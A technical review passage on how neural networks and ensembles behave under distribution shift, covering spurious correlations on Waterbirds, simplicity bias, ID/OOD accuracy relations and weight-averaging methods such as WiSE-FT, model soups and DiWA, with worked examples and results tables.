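Kang and colleagues trained models on eight datasets. The shifts included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet classes, blurred faces, skin images from other countries and product reviews by new customers. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the model's predictions generally came to the constant. The evidence from the reviews is weaker because they kept only reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model is likely to be less confident about those anyway.

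This happens because the signal from shifted inputs weakens as it passes through the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a learned constant, called the bias term. After training, the matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the representations of training inputs lie mostly along them. The representations of shifted inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the matrices pass on less of the signal. If five layers in a row each lost a fifth of it, only about a third would remain. The learned constants then dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the network's output was close to $c^*$.

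They also prove a version of this for deep ReLU networks. Training drives the weight matrices towards responding to a single direction, and if a layer's representation has almost no component along that direction, the final output is small. The evidence that shifted inputs have so small a component comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

Kang and colleagues did not study ensembles, but their result implies that averaging helps little once predictions are close to the constant. The constant depends only on the training labels and the loss function, so all members of a deep ensemble share it, and their predictions become nearly identical as they approach it. For example, if half the members give all their probability to the correct one of ten classes and half to the same wrong class, the average Brier score is 1.00, of which 0.50 is variance that averaging removes. If each prediction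 is mixed with the constant in equal parts, the score is 0.725 and the variance 0.125. With nine parts constant to one part prediction, the score is 0.829 and the variance 0.005.

The corruptions that Ovadia and colleagues tested do not seem to reach that stage. Their ensembles' advantage was still growing at the upper quartile, where a single CIFAR-10 network had a slightly higher log loss than the constant and so had not fully reverted to it. Disagreement between members probably rises at first, as Fort and colleagues observed, and falls only under more extreme shifts.

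Results on rotated and displaced MNIST digits also show the benefit of low confidence under strong shift. All the methods that Ovadia and colleagues tested lost accuracy at similar rates. An approximate Bayesian network had the best Brier score under strong shift, although it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. It was also the least confident method.

### Exceptions, and outputs that grow

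Some inputs push predictions away from the constant. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial MNIST images did this, and that they produced stronger signals in every layer than ordinary digits did. Impulse noise had the same effect on a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Its estimates rose as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same faces moved the estimates towards the constant. If every member of an ensemble had learned the same cue, they would all overestimate the age, and averaging would not correct the error.

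A change of scale can also make outputs grow, as it did in some of the random-feature models. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf addressed this problem in 2019 in a paper on why ReLU networks make high-confidence predictions far from the training data. Because a ReLU unit's output scales with its input, a network without bias terms satisfies, for any positive number α,

$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x).$$

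With bias terms, the output still approaches a straight line in α, because each unit stays either on or off once α is large enough. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73%. Without bias terms, multiplying the input by ten changes the scores to 20 and 10, which raises that probability to more than 99.99%.

Ensemble members that favour different classes would then disagree more and more sharply, and averaging them would remain useful. Averaging would not help if they favoured the same wrong class. This does not contradict Kang and colleagues' theorem, which limits the length of the inputs and depends on their direction. Pixel values have a fixed range, so blur, noise and rotation cannot move an image arbitrarily far along one line.

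### Weighting members for severe shifts

Equal weights make sense when ensemble members differ only in their seeds. When the members are different models, some may perform much better than others under a shift, and choosing the weights can reduce bias as well as variance. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) proposes a way to choose the weights for shifts in class frequencies.

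Let $r_c(w)$ be the Brier score on class c of an ensemble with weights w, and let $q^0$ be the class frequencies in a labelled reference set. If a shift changes the frequencies to q and nothing else, the new loss is the average of the $r_c(w)$ weighted by q. The user sets a target loss τ, somewhat above the loss on the reference set. The method then looks for the weights with the lowest "fragility",

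$$\kappa(w)=\sup_{q\ne q^0}\frac{\sum_c q_c\,r_c(w)-\tau}{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,q^0)},$$

or zero if no shift can push the loss above the target. The denominator, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the frequencies have moved.

With two equally common classes and a target of 0.5, weights that give losses of 0.2 and 0.6 have an average loss of 0.4 and a fragility of about 0.16. Weights that give losses of 0.35 and 0.5 have a higher average, 0.425, but a fragility of zero, so the method selects them. It finds such weights by alternating between computing the most damaging class frequencies and adjusting the weights to lower the loss under them.

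Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight language models. For the most severe shift, they tested on only the hardest class of SST-5 (film reviews graded by sentiment) and of TREC (questions sorted by type). They also used two natural shifts, CivilComments (toxic comments about different demographic groups) and HuffPost (news headlines from later years). The table gives accuracy in per cent. Group DRO minimises the worst loss over a set of possible shifts, and SRM (Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar worst-case approach to ensemble weights.

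| How the weights were chosen | SST-5, hardest class | TREC, hardest class | CivilComments, worst group | HuffPost, worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 28.3 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 76.8 |
| SRM | 29.3 | 67.7 | 55.1 | 77.0 |
| Group DRO | 32.5 | 69.9 | 57.7 | 75.6 |
| Robust Satisficing Ensemble | 36.3 | 72.0 | 59.7 | 77.2 |

Equal weights gave 25.1% accuracy on SST-5 and 61.7% on TREC, so the choice of weights added more than ten points on each. Over all strengths of shift, the new method beat the best single model by 2.8 points on TREC but only 0.4 on SST-5. On SST-5, raising the target τ towards 0.9 improved accuracy under the severe shift but lowered it on unshifted data.

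The fragility guarantee assumes that inputs within each class stay the same, so that $r_c(w)$ does not change. Blur and noise break this assumption because they make every class harder to recognise. The gains on CivilComments and HuffPost suggest that the weights can still help when the assumption holds only roughly, but Cetinkaya and colleagues tested only text. For corrupted images, the weights would have to come from labelled examples with similar corruption, and they could help only if some ensemble members still recognised what others missed.

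## Waterbirds: when the label goes with the background

A spurious feature can make a wider model worse on the examples that matter after a shift. Hao and colleagues' theory, in which width helps, doesn't cover such features because it assumes a fixed labelling rule. The standard test case is Waterbirds, where a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite photographs, each made by placing a bird cut from one picture on a background from another. The training set has 4,795 images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) counts only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so the background matches the bird in 95% of the images.

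The two bird types and two backgrounds form four groups, and a model's worst-group error is its highest error on any of them. If a shift makes the rare groups common, the average error moves towards the error on those groups.

### Width with and without reweighting

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the width of random-feature models on Waterbirds. They passed each image through a pretrained ResNet-18, took random projections of its output and trained only the weights on those projections. They also trained ResNet-10s of different widths on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with far more blond women than blond men. Average test error kept falling as the models grew well beyond the size needed to fit every training image.

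The worst-group error depended on the training objective. With plain training, which minimises the average loss, it was high at every width. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, repeated the Waterbirds experiment and found that this error stayed around 50% once the model had more than 1,000 features. The usual remedy is reweighting, which weights each image in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Reweighting gave small models a much lower worst-group error, but most of this benefit disappeared in models wide enough to fit all the images, even though their average error was lower.

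### Why memorising the exceptions is cheap

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result with a linear model that has one feature for the bird, one for the background and a very large number of noise features. The noise features stand in for extra width because they let the model memorize individual images. Many sets of weights then fit the training data, and training finds the set with the smallest norm.

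A simplified version can be worked out by hand. Take 100 images with labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1. The background feature $a_i$ equals the label in 95 images and has the opposite sign in the other 5. The bird feature $x_i$ is harder to read, so it equals the label in 80 images and has the opposite sign in 20, in the same proportions on both kinds of background. Each image also has a noise vector of length 1, perpendicular to those of all the other images. Whatever the two features get wrong, the model has to correct using the noise, so the squared length of its weights is

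$$w_{\text{bg}}^2+w_{\text{bird}}^2+\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big(y_i-w_{\text{bg}}\,a_i-w_{\text{bird}}\,x_i\big)^2 .$$

A model that uses only the background, with weight 1, is off by 2 on five images. Memorising those exceptions brings the squared length of its weights to 1 + 5 × 4 = 21. A model that uses only the bird is off by 2 on twenty images, so its squared length is 1 + 20 × 4 = 81. The best combination has a background weight of 0.80, a bird weight of 0.16 and a squared length of 17.8. On a new image the memorised noise contributes almost nothing, so the background always decides the answer because its weight is larger than the bird's.

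The table compares this wide model with a narrow one that has only the two meaningful features. The average error is for new images with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set.

| Model and training | Background weight | Bird weight | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, plain | 0.81 | 0.16 | 5% | 100% |
| Narrow, reweighted | 0 | 0.60 | 20% | 20% |
| Wide, plain | 0.80 | 0.16 | 5% | 100% |
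| Wide, reweighted | 0.80 | 0.16 | 5% | 100% |
| Wide, balanced subset of 10 images | 0 | 0.55 | 20% | 20% |

Reweighting makes the five exceptions count as much as the other 95 images together. The background is then right exactly half the time, so the narrow model gives it no weight. The wide model already has zero loss on every image, so reweighting has no effect on it.

In this example, the model relies on whichever feature has fewer exceptions. Which one that is depends on two data properties that Sagawa and colleagues identify: the size of the majority and how clean the spurious feature is compared with the core feature. If the bird feature misled the model in only 2 of 100 images, the weights would be about 0.29 for the background and 0.70 for the bird, and the error would be 2% in every group. In their simulations, width did the most harm when the majority was large and the spurious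 feature was much less noisy than the core one. They also prove that when both conditions are extreme, a very wide model misclassifies most minority inputs.

The last row of the table shows their remedy, which is to discard majority examples until the groups are equal in size. Unlike reweighting, this changes how many exceptions each feature has. In the experiments, it gave wide models a low worst-group error, which reweighting had failed to do. But it discards more than 95% of the Waterbirds training set, leaving 56 images per group, or 224 in all. It also requires knowing each image's group.

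### A built-in penalty that favours the background

In the example above, the background was useful because the bird was hard to recognize. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show that a wide model will also use a background that adds no information about the label beyond what the bird provides. In their setup, the label depends only on the core feature, and the spurious feature is correlated with the core feature.

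Suppose the core and spurious features each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the label equals the core feature. With plenty of data, ordinary least squares gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious one a weight of 0. Adding a ridge penalty of 0.25 changes the weights to 0.66 and 0.22. The penalty shrinks the core weight, and the correlated spurious feature makes up for part of that reduction.

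A wide random-feature model has such a penalty built in, as Tripuraneni and colleagues' formulas also show. Bombari and Mondelli prove that when D is much larger than n, the model's prediction at a new input approaches that of linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{p}{n}\,\omega+\frac{p}{\mu^2 D}\,\lambda ,$$

where λ is the explicit penalty, μ is the slope of the activation's best-fitting line, and ω measures the nonlinear remainder as before. The first term stays even when λ is zero. To check this, they compared two activations without an explicit penalty. The model with ω near 0.1 relied on the spurious feature, while the one with ω near 0.01 hardly did.

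Only the second term contains the width, and it shrinks as D grows. So this mechanism explains why a wide model picks up the background when an unpenalised linear model does not, but it does not predict that widening the model further will do more harm. Averaging models with different seeds would not help, because they all approach the same linear regression.

Tuning on ordinary validation data can make the problem worse. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty still increases reliance on the spurious feature. Their proof assumes that the data set is large relative to the number of input dimensions and that the core feature's covariance meets a certain condition. Relying on the spurious feature can lower in-distribution loss because a blue background helps predict "boat" as long as boats tend to appear on blue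 backgrounds.

### Larger pretrained networks

Pham and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about size. They trained ResNets, VGG networks and MobileNets on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT language models on MultiNLI. The task in MultiNLI is to say how one sentence relates to another, and words such as "never" tend to go with contradictions. They varied depth and width, and used plain training until the networks fitted the training data almost completely.

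Worst-group error did not rise with network size in any series. It stayed about the same for networks trained from scratch. For pretrained networks, it fell with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but hardly changed on CelebA. Replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152 lowered the error on Waterbirds by about 18%.

These findings are consistent with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found no harm from width under plain training. A small model trained this way already relies on the background, as the first row of the table shows, so added width can do little further harm. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds for plain training. Group DRO, which needs group labels, had reached 84.6%. The advice from Pham and colleagues to prefer larger pretrained networks is therefore meant for cases without group labels.

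The improvement with size is harder to explain by the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues kept the pretrained features of their Waterbirds models fixed and changed only the number of random projections, but a larger pretrained network has different features, which may make the bird easier to recognise. In the worked example, this would be like reducing the bird feature's exceptions from 20 towards 2. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) make a similar assumption in the theory of *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, where a stronger pretrained model separates core features from background features more cleanly. The experiments on Waterbirds did not measure how cleanly the features were separated.

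LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the benefit of size also depends on how one balances the classes. Class balancing makes waterbirds and landbirds count equally and, unlike group balancing, doesn't require knowing the backgrounds. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger networks had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points among networks that fitted all the training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased. When they repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes, the trend on Waterbirds became much more favourable to larger networks.

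No single balancing method worked on every dataset. Showing the smaller class more often, or giving it more weight in the loss, made worst-group accuracy collapse late in training on CelebA and CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the few minority examples in the smaller class, which resembles the failure of reweighting in Sagawa and colleagues' wide models. Discarding examples from the larger class worked better on CelebA but worse on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds there by 3.31 to 1, so discarding landbirds at random until the classes are equal leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water backgrounds.

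### Ensembles whose members share a shortcut

Averaging can help with a spurious feature only if some members rely on it less than others. In the worked example, all members rely on it equally, because the smallest weights that fit the data are the same for every seed. Trained networks might differ more, since their features depend on the seed.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this on data with features of known simplicity. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. In one synthetic data set, a single cut separates the classes along the first coordinate. Along each of the other coordinates, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. An image version stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A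 zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half identifies the class.

Shuffling a feature among the test examples, so that it no longer predicted the label, showed whether the networks relied on it. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, chance level for two classes, while shuffling all the complex features made essentially no difference. The networks had ignored the complex features, even though these predicted the label perfectly. This tendency to rely on the simplest available feature is called simplicity bias.

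Simplicity bias differs from the mechanism in Sagawa and colleagues' model, where the classifier relies on the background because it has fewer exceptions. In Shah and colleagues' data, neither kind of feature has exceptions, yet the networks relied on the simple one, the first coordinate. They did so even in a version where it was less reliable than the banded coordinates. A tenth of the examples in that version had an ambiguous first coordinate, so no straight cut along it could exceed 95% accuracy, while the banded coordinates still allowed 100%.

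Ensembles did not correct this, because the members relied on the same simple feature and misclassified the same examples. Averaging helped only when all the features were equally simple and different seeds could lead members to learn different ones. That case is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view data, where each network learns some of several comparable features. When the spurious feature is much simpler than the core one, networks rely on it whatever the seed.

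These data sets exaggerate the effect because their designers chose features that differ sharply in simplicity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such results came from partly artificial data, where features are relatively easy to define. They give a more general definition and show that networks with one hidden layer have the bias.

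*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, varied how easy the shortcut was to learn. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit had its own set of background photographs, from 1 to 64 per digit, so a network could get every training label right by memorising which photographs belonged to which digit. With more photographs per digit, the network had more to memorise. For the main test, Hidayat reassigned the same photographs to other digits, which made the shortcut misleading.

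Most of the experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters, trained with squared error. With eight backgrounds per digit, one network classified 71.3% of the reassigned images correctly, and an ensemble of eight networks classified 88.4% correctly. This gain of 17.1 points was the largest in the main test, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.4 to 26.8. The share of images classified as the background's original digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%.

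Averaging helped little when there were very few backgrounds or very many. With very few, the predictions followed the background almost every time. With four, the ensemble raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more, a single network already scored above 91%. This pattern suggests that members disagree mainly when the shortcut is neither trivial nor very hard to memorise, although Hidayat did not measure which members relied on it. Averaging should also help when members rely on different spurious features.

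When Hidayat tested on new photographs instead of reassigned ones, the gain peaked earlier and higher, at 21.9 points with four backgrounds per digit. A new photograph is not associated with a particular wrong digit, so the members are less likely to make the same mistake. However, this test also changes the kind of background, so it measures reliance on the shortcut less directly.

The gain from averaging depended heavily on the loss function. With log loss, which is more common for classification, the largest gain in the main test was 5.3 points, at 16 backgrounds per digit. With squared error, the largest gain was at eight backgrounds per digit. At that setting, the reported differences between the two losses imply that log loss gave an accuracy of about 38% with one network and 37% with eight, so averaging did not help.

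Larger single networks had mixed results. At eight backgrounds, two Wide ResNets with 175,000 and 369,000 parameters reached 13.0% and 26.6% accuracy, far below the small LeNet. Hidayat suggests that networks with more capacity can memorise more backgrounds before they have to learn the digits. But at 16 backgrounds, the larger Wide ResNet was 25.4 points more accurate than an ensemble of two smaller ones with nearly the same total number of parameters. The two designs differ in depth, so this is weak evidence about the effect of width. The comparison also excludes runs that had not learned the training distribution well.

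Hidayat's thesis is careful, with 20 runs for each LeNet result, but it does not test Waterbirds, and its data are artificial, with a shortcut that predicts the training label perfectly. The thesis and Shah and colleagues' experiments together support the limited conclusion that averaging over seeds can weaken a shortcut that only some training runs learn fully, but does not remove one that they all learn.

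### When better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy

Abe and colleagues judged ensembles against a line along which OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy. A spurious feature can reverse that relation. The worked example shows this if its two features become noisy measurements. The bird feature equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the background feature equals +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The background matches the bird in 95% of training images. A classifier gives weight t to the background and 1 − t to the bird. The table shows its accuracy on images like the training set, on images where half of the backgrounds match, and on mismatched images alone.

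| Background weight t | 95% matching | 50% matching | Mismatched only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 83% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% | 13% |

From the first row to the third, ID accuracy rises by ten points while accuracy on the evenly mixed images falls by eleven. From the third row to the fourth, ID accuracy barely changes while OOD accuracy falls by another 17 points. ID accuracy is therefore almost useless for choosing between the models. In Miller and colleagues' toy model, a random shift was nearly perpendicular to the classifier's weights, whereas the shift here reverses a feature the classifier has learned to use.

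Such reversals also occur outside toy models. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found them in several real data sets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They point out that in these cases, a study that keeps only the models with the best ID scores will miss the best OOD models. It may therefore fail to notice the reversal.

In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, a spurious feature alone did not reverse the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks, of five architectures and various widths, to recognise 30 kinds of object in satellite images. In the training data, the type of object was correlated with the region of the world. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy still rose together. With heavy label noise, the correlation between them turned negative among networks that fitted every noisy label. It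 remained positive but weaker among networks that did not fit them all because they were narrower, more strongly regularised or stopped early. On coloured MNIST digits, the correlation was likewise positive at low label noise and negative at high noise.

Their explanation resembles Hao and colleagues' account of stored noise, but here the shift pushes the predictions in a consistent direction. Suppose a model fitting wrong labels gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 irrelevant features, and the shift moves each feature by 0.2 on average in the direction that lowers the score. The score drops by 2, enough to reverse a correct prediction with a score of 1. If each feature also moves randomly with a standard deviation of 1, that changes the score by only about 0.3, because most of these movements cancel.

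In linear simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, ID accuracy rose with the size of the training set, but with noisy labels OOD accuracy fell because the model had more wrong labels to store. Their theorem requires the average shift to oppose the learned weights. They consider this a mild condition because a shift is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights. In high dimensions, however, an unrelated shift is nearly perpendicular and may do little harm. The satellite experiment therefore gives better evidence than the theorem does that reversals can happen in practice.

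If the line were reversed, Abe and colleagues' result would no longer be reassuring for ensembles. An ensemble that stayed on the reversed line while improving its ID accuracy would lose OOD accuracy. But averaging can cancel some of the stored noise, so the ensemble might instead move off the line. The satellite experiment compared single networks, so it does not show which would happen.

### Which of the fitting rules a learner prefers

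When several rules fit the training data, the OOD result depends on something other than how well a model fits. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. One rule that fits the training data perfectly is to identify the animal. Another is to identify the animal and swap the answer whenever that pixel is not red. The two rules agree on every training image but give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow.

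Aaronson and colleagues propose that learners should prefer sparse rules, which depend on few input features. They prove that if the true rule uses at most k of the p features, then with enough examples, any rule that also uses at most k features and fits the training data will have low error after a shift. This holds if the features used by either rule have the same joint distribution before and after the shift, while all other features may change arbitrarily. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

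An experiment with census data illustrates the idea. A model trained on Californians predicted whether people in Texas earned more than $50,000, and a penalty on the weights controlled how many of 711 input columns it used. With about 102 columns, accuracy was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 702 columns, it was still 87.6% in California but only 77.3% in Texas. Ordinary validation data barely revealed the difference. The experiment shows an association between sparsity and transfer, but does not test the theorem's condition directly.

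Selecting the sparsest rule would not always favour the bird over the background. In Hidayat's data, the digit and the background both predict every training label, so if each counts as a single feature, the two rules are equally sparse. The theorem gives no guarantee for the background rule, because the shift changes how the two features occur together, but it also gives no reason to reject that rule during training. Sparsity is more likely to help on Waterbirds, because the simple background rule fails on its 240 mismatched images. A wide model fits those images by memorising each one as an exception, which makes its rule far from sparse. Averaging over seeds does not change the training procedure's bias towards that rule.

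## Averaging fine-tuned image classifiers

Some of the largest OOD gains from averaging come from image classifiers that start from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning, which trains such a network further on data for one task, usually raises accuracy on that task but can lower it on shifted images. Averaging the fine-tuned network with the original, or with other fine-tuned copies, can recover the lost accuracy and sometimes improves accuracy on both kinds of data. These gains can exceed what ID accuracy predicts. The extra robustness seems to come mainly from pretraining, and averaging helps preserve it.

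### Averaging weights instead of predictions

An ordinary ensemble runs K networks and averages their outputs. Weight averaging takes the mean of each weight across the K networks and runs the single network that results, so it costs no more to use than one member. Write $\theta_k$ for the weights of member k, $\bar\theta$ for their mean and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the output f. Expanding the output around the mean gives

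$$f(x,\theta_k)\approx f(x,\bar\theta)+\nabla f\cdot(\theta_k-\bar\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta_k-\bar\theta)^\top H\,(\theta_k-\bar\theta).$$

The members' deviations from the mean sum to zero, so the middle term disappears when averaged over the members. The remaining difference between the two methods is on the order of the squared distance between the weights, so weight averaging approximates an ensemble when the members' weights are close together. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the class scores are linear in the trained weights and the two methods agree exactly.

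Averaging weights can fail even in a tiny network with the output f = abx. Weights (a, b) of (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) both give 0.99x, and their average, (1, 1), gives nearly the same output, x. But weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give x, while their average, (0, 0), gives 0 for every x. Networks trained from different random starts are more like the second pair, and averaging their weights usually gives a network no better than guessing. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually stay close enough to each other for averaging to work.

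### WiSE-FT and model soups on ImageNet variants

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to CLIP, a network that learned to match images from the web with their captions. CLIP can classify an image zero-shot, meaning without any training on ImageNet, by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". The paper's method, WiSE-FT, averages the zero-shot weights with the weights after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

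The table shows the percentage accuracy of a large CLIP model. The five shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet (objects in unusual scenes) and ImageNet-A (photographs that an earlier network misclassified). Both WiSE-FT rows use equal weights for the two networks.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
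| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, last layer | 83.7 | 76.3 | 79.7 | 75.9 |
| WiSE-FT, all layers | 86.8 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning all layers raised accuracy by almost ten points on ImageNet but lowered it by nearly five on the shifted sets. The averaged network did better than both of the networks it was made from on every measure in the table. Ordinary validation data would not have shown the drop caused by fine-tuning. For a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

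Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the weights of many fine-tuned networks without including the original. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model 72 times on ImageNet with different learning rates, data augmentation and other settings. A uniform soup averages all 72 networks. A greedy soup starts with the best network on held-out ImageNet images and adds another only if the soup's accuracy on those images does not fall. The greedy soup here kept five networks.

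| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network on ImageNet | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Second best | 79.9 | 43.9 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble of predictions | 81.2 | 50.8 |
| Greedy ensemble of predictions | 81.9 | 49.4 |

The ensembles did slightly better on ImageNet and the soups slightly better under shift, but both differences were small compared with the gain over the best single network. With a much larger pretrained network, the greedy soup reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, and 85.0% under shift. The single network that did best on held-out images reached 90.72% and 84.4%.

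Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximation for when a soup of two networks beats their ensemble. Let the soup's weights be $(1-t)\theta_0+t\theta_1$, let $\Delta f$ be the difference between the two networks' class scores, and let β be a factor that adjusts confidence. The difference in log loss is

$$L_{\text{soup}}-L_{\text{ens}}\approx\frac{t(1-t)}{2}\left[-\frac{d^2L_{\text{soup}}}{dt^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{Var}_Y(\Delta f_Y)\right],$$

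where the class Y follows the soup's predicted probabilities. The first term favours the soup if the loss forms a bowl between the two networks. The second favours the ensemble, and it is small if the networks agree or the soup is confident. The approximation tracked the measured differences well except at the highest learning rate, which carried networks far from their shared start.

### Diverse Weight Averaging on DomainBed

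In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) tested a similar method, DiWA, on the DomainBed benchmark. Each of its five datasets contains several domains, such as photographs, clip art and product pictures. A network trains on all but one domain and is tested on the remaining one. They fine-tuned ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets, with the new last layer starting either from random weights or from weights fitted beforehand.

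| Method | Random last layer | Fitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run on validation data | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Weights averaged along one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Predictions of 20 runs averaged | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Weights of 20 runs averaged (DiWA) | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Weights of 60 runs averaged (DiWA) | 67.1 | 68.0 |

Averaging weights along a single run gave most of the improvement. Averaging across separate runs raised accuracy further, especially on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, where 60 runs reached 72.8% compared with 71.5% for one averaged run. Averaging 20 sets of weights and averaging 20 sets of predictions gave nearly the same accuracy, so DiWA's main practical advantage is that it needs only one network at test time.

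The 68.0% was 1.1 points above the best earlier method in Ramé and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50s. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies weight averaging to language models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning, interpolating between earlier and later weights. The averaged models were more likely to produce at least one correct answer in several attempts, and they gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Weight averaging therefore remains useful, but these tests concern varied answers more than distribution shift. *Asymmetric Duos* warns that networks fine-tuned from one start may be too similar for averaging, which is still a concern. DiWA and model soups try to avoid this by varying the training settings as well as the seed.

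### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

Ramé and colleagues explain these gains by splitting the expected squared error of a weight-averaged network into four parts. In the notation used for ensembles, with c for the covariance between two members' predictions, the error at an input is

$$b^2+\frac{v}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,c+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The first three terms are the ordinary ensemble formula, since c = rv. The last term, locality, is the error added by averaging weights instead of predictions. $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance from the mean weights to the farthest member. More varied training lowers the covariance but tends to move the weights apart. DiWA therefore uses a shared initialization and only moderate differences in learning rate, weight decay and dropout. The averaged network could do worse than its members when the settings were extreme or the last layers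 started from different random values.

To relate bias to the kind of shift, let $g_S$ be the labelling rule in training and $g_T$ the rule after the shift. Suppose that the average model $\bar f$ has learned $g_S$ almost perfectly on inputs of the kinds found in the training data. The squared bias after the shift is then approximately

$$\int_{\text{seen}}(g_T-g_S)^2\,p_T(x)\,dx+\int_{\text{unseen}}(g_T-\bar f)^2\,p_T(x)\,dx,$$

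where $p_T$ is the density of the shifted inputs. The first term measures what Ramé and colleagues call correlation shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes. Averaging more models doesn't reduce it, because all of them learned the old relation.

New kinds of input, which they call diversity shift, mainly affect the variance in their account. They treat a wide network as a Gaussian process with kernel κ. If each training input has similarity λ to itself and almost none to the others, the variance at x is about

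$$v(x)\approx\kappa(x,x)-\frac1\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(x,x_i)^2.$$

When λ and κ(x, x) are both 1, the variance is 0 at a training input, 0.5 at an input with similarity 0.5 to two training inputs, and 1 at an input unlike any of them. Ramé and colleagues conclude that averaging helps under diversity shift, where variance dominates, but not under correlation shift, where bias dominates.

Results on ColoredMNIST directly support the second half of that conclusion. In this two-class digit task, colour predicts the label in training but the opposite label in one test domain. Ramé and colleagues found that the average of 20 networks was 10.6% accurate in that domain, below the 50% expected from guessing.

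The first half is less well supported. The variance formula shows that variance grows as inputs become less familiar, but not that it exceeds the bias, and the second bias term, for unseen inputs, can also grow. Yang and colleagues found that most of the added loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, whose correct labels do not change, came from bias. Pretraining may reduce this bias by giving new and old inputs similar internal representations, which would help explain why averaging works better for fine-tuned networks.

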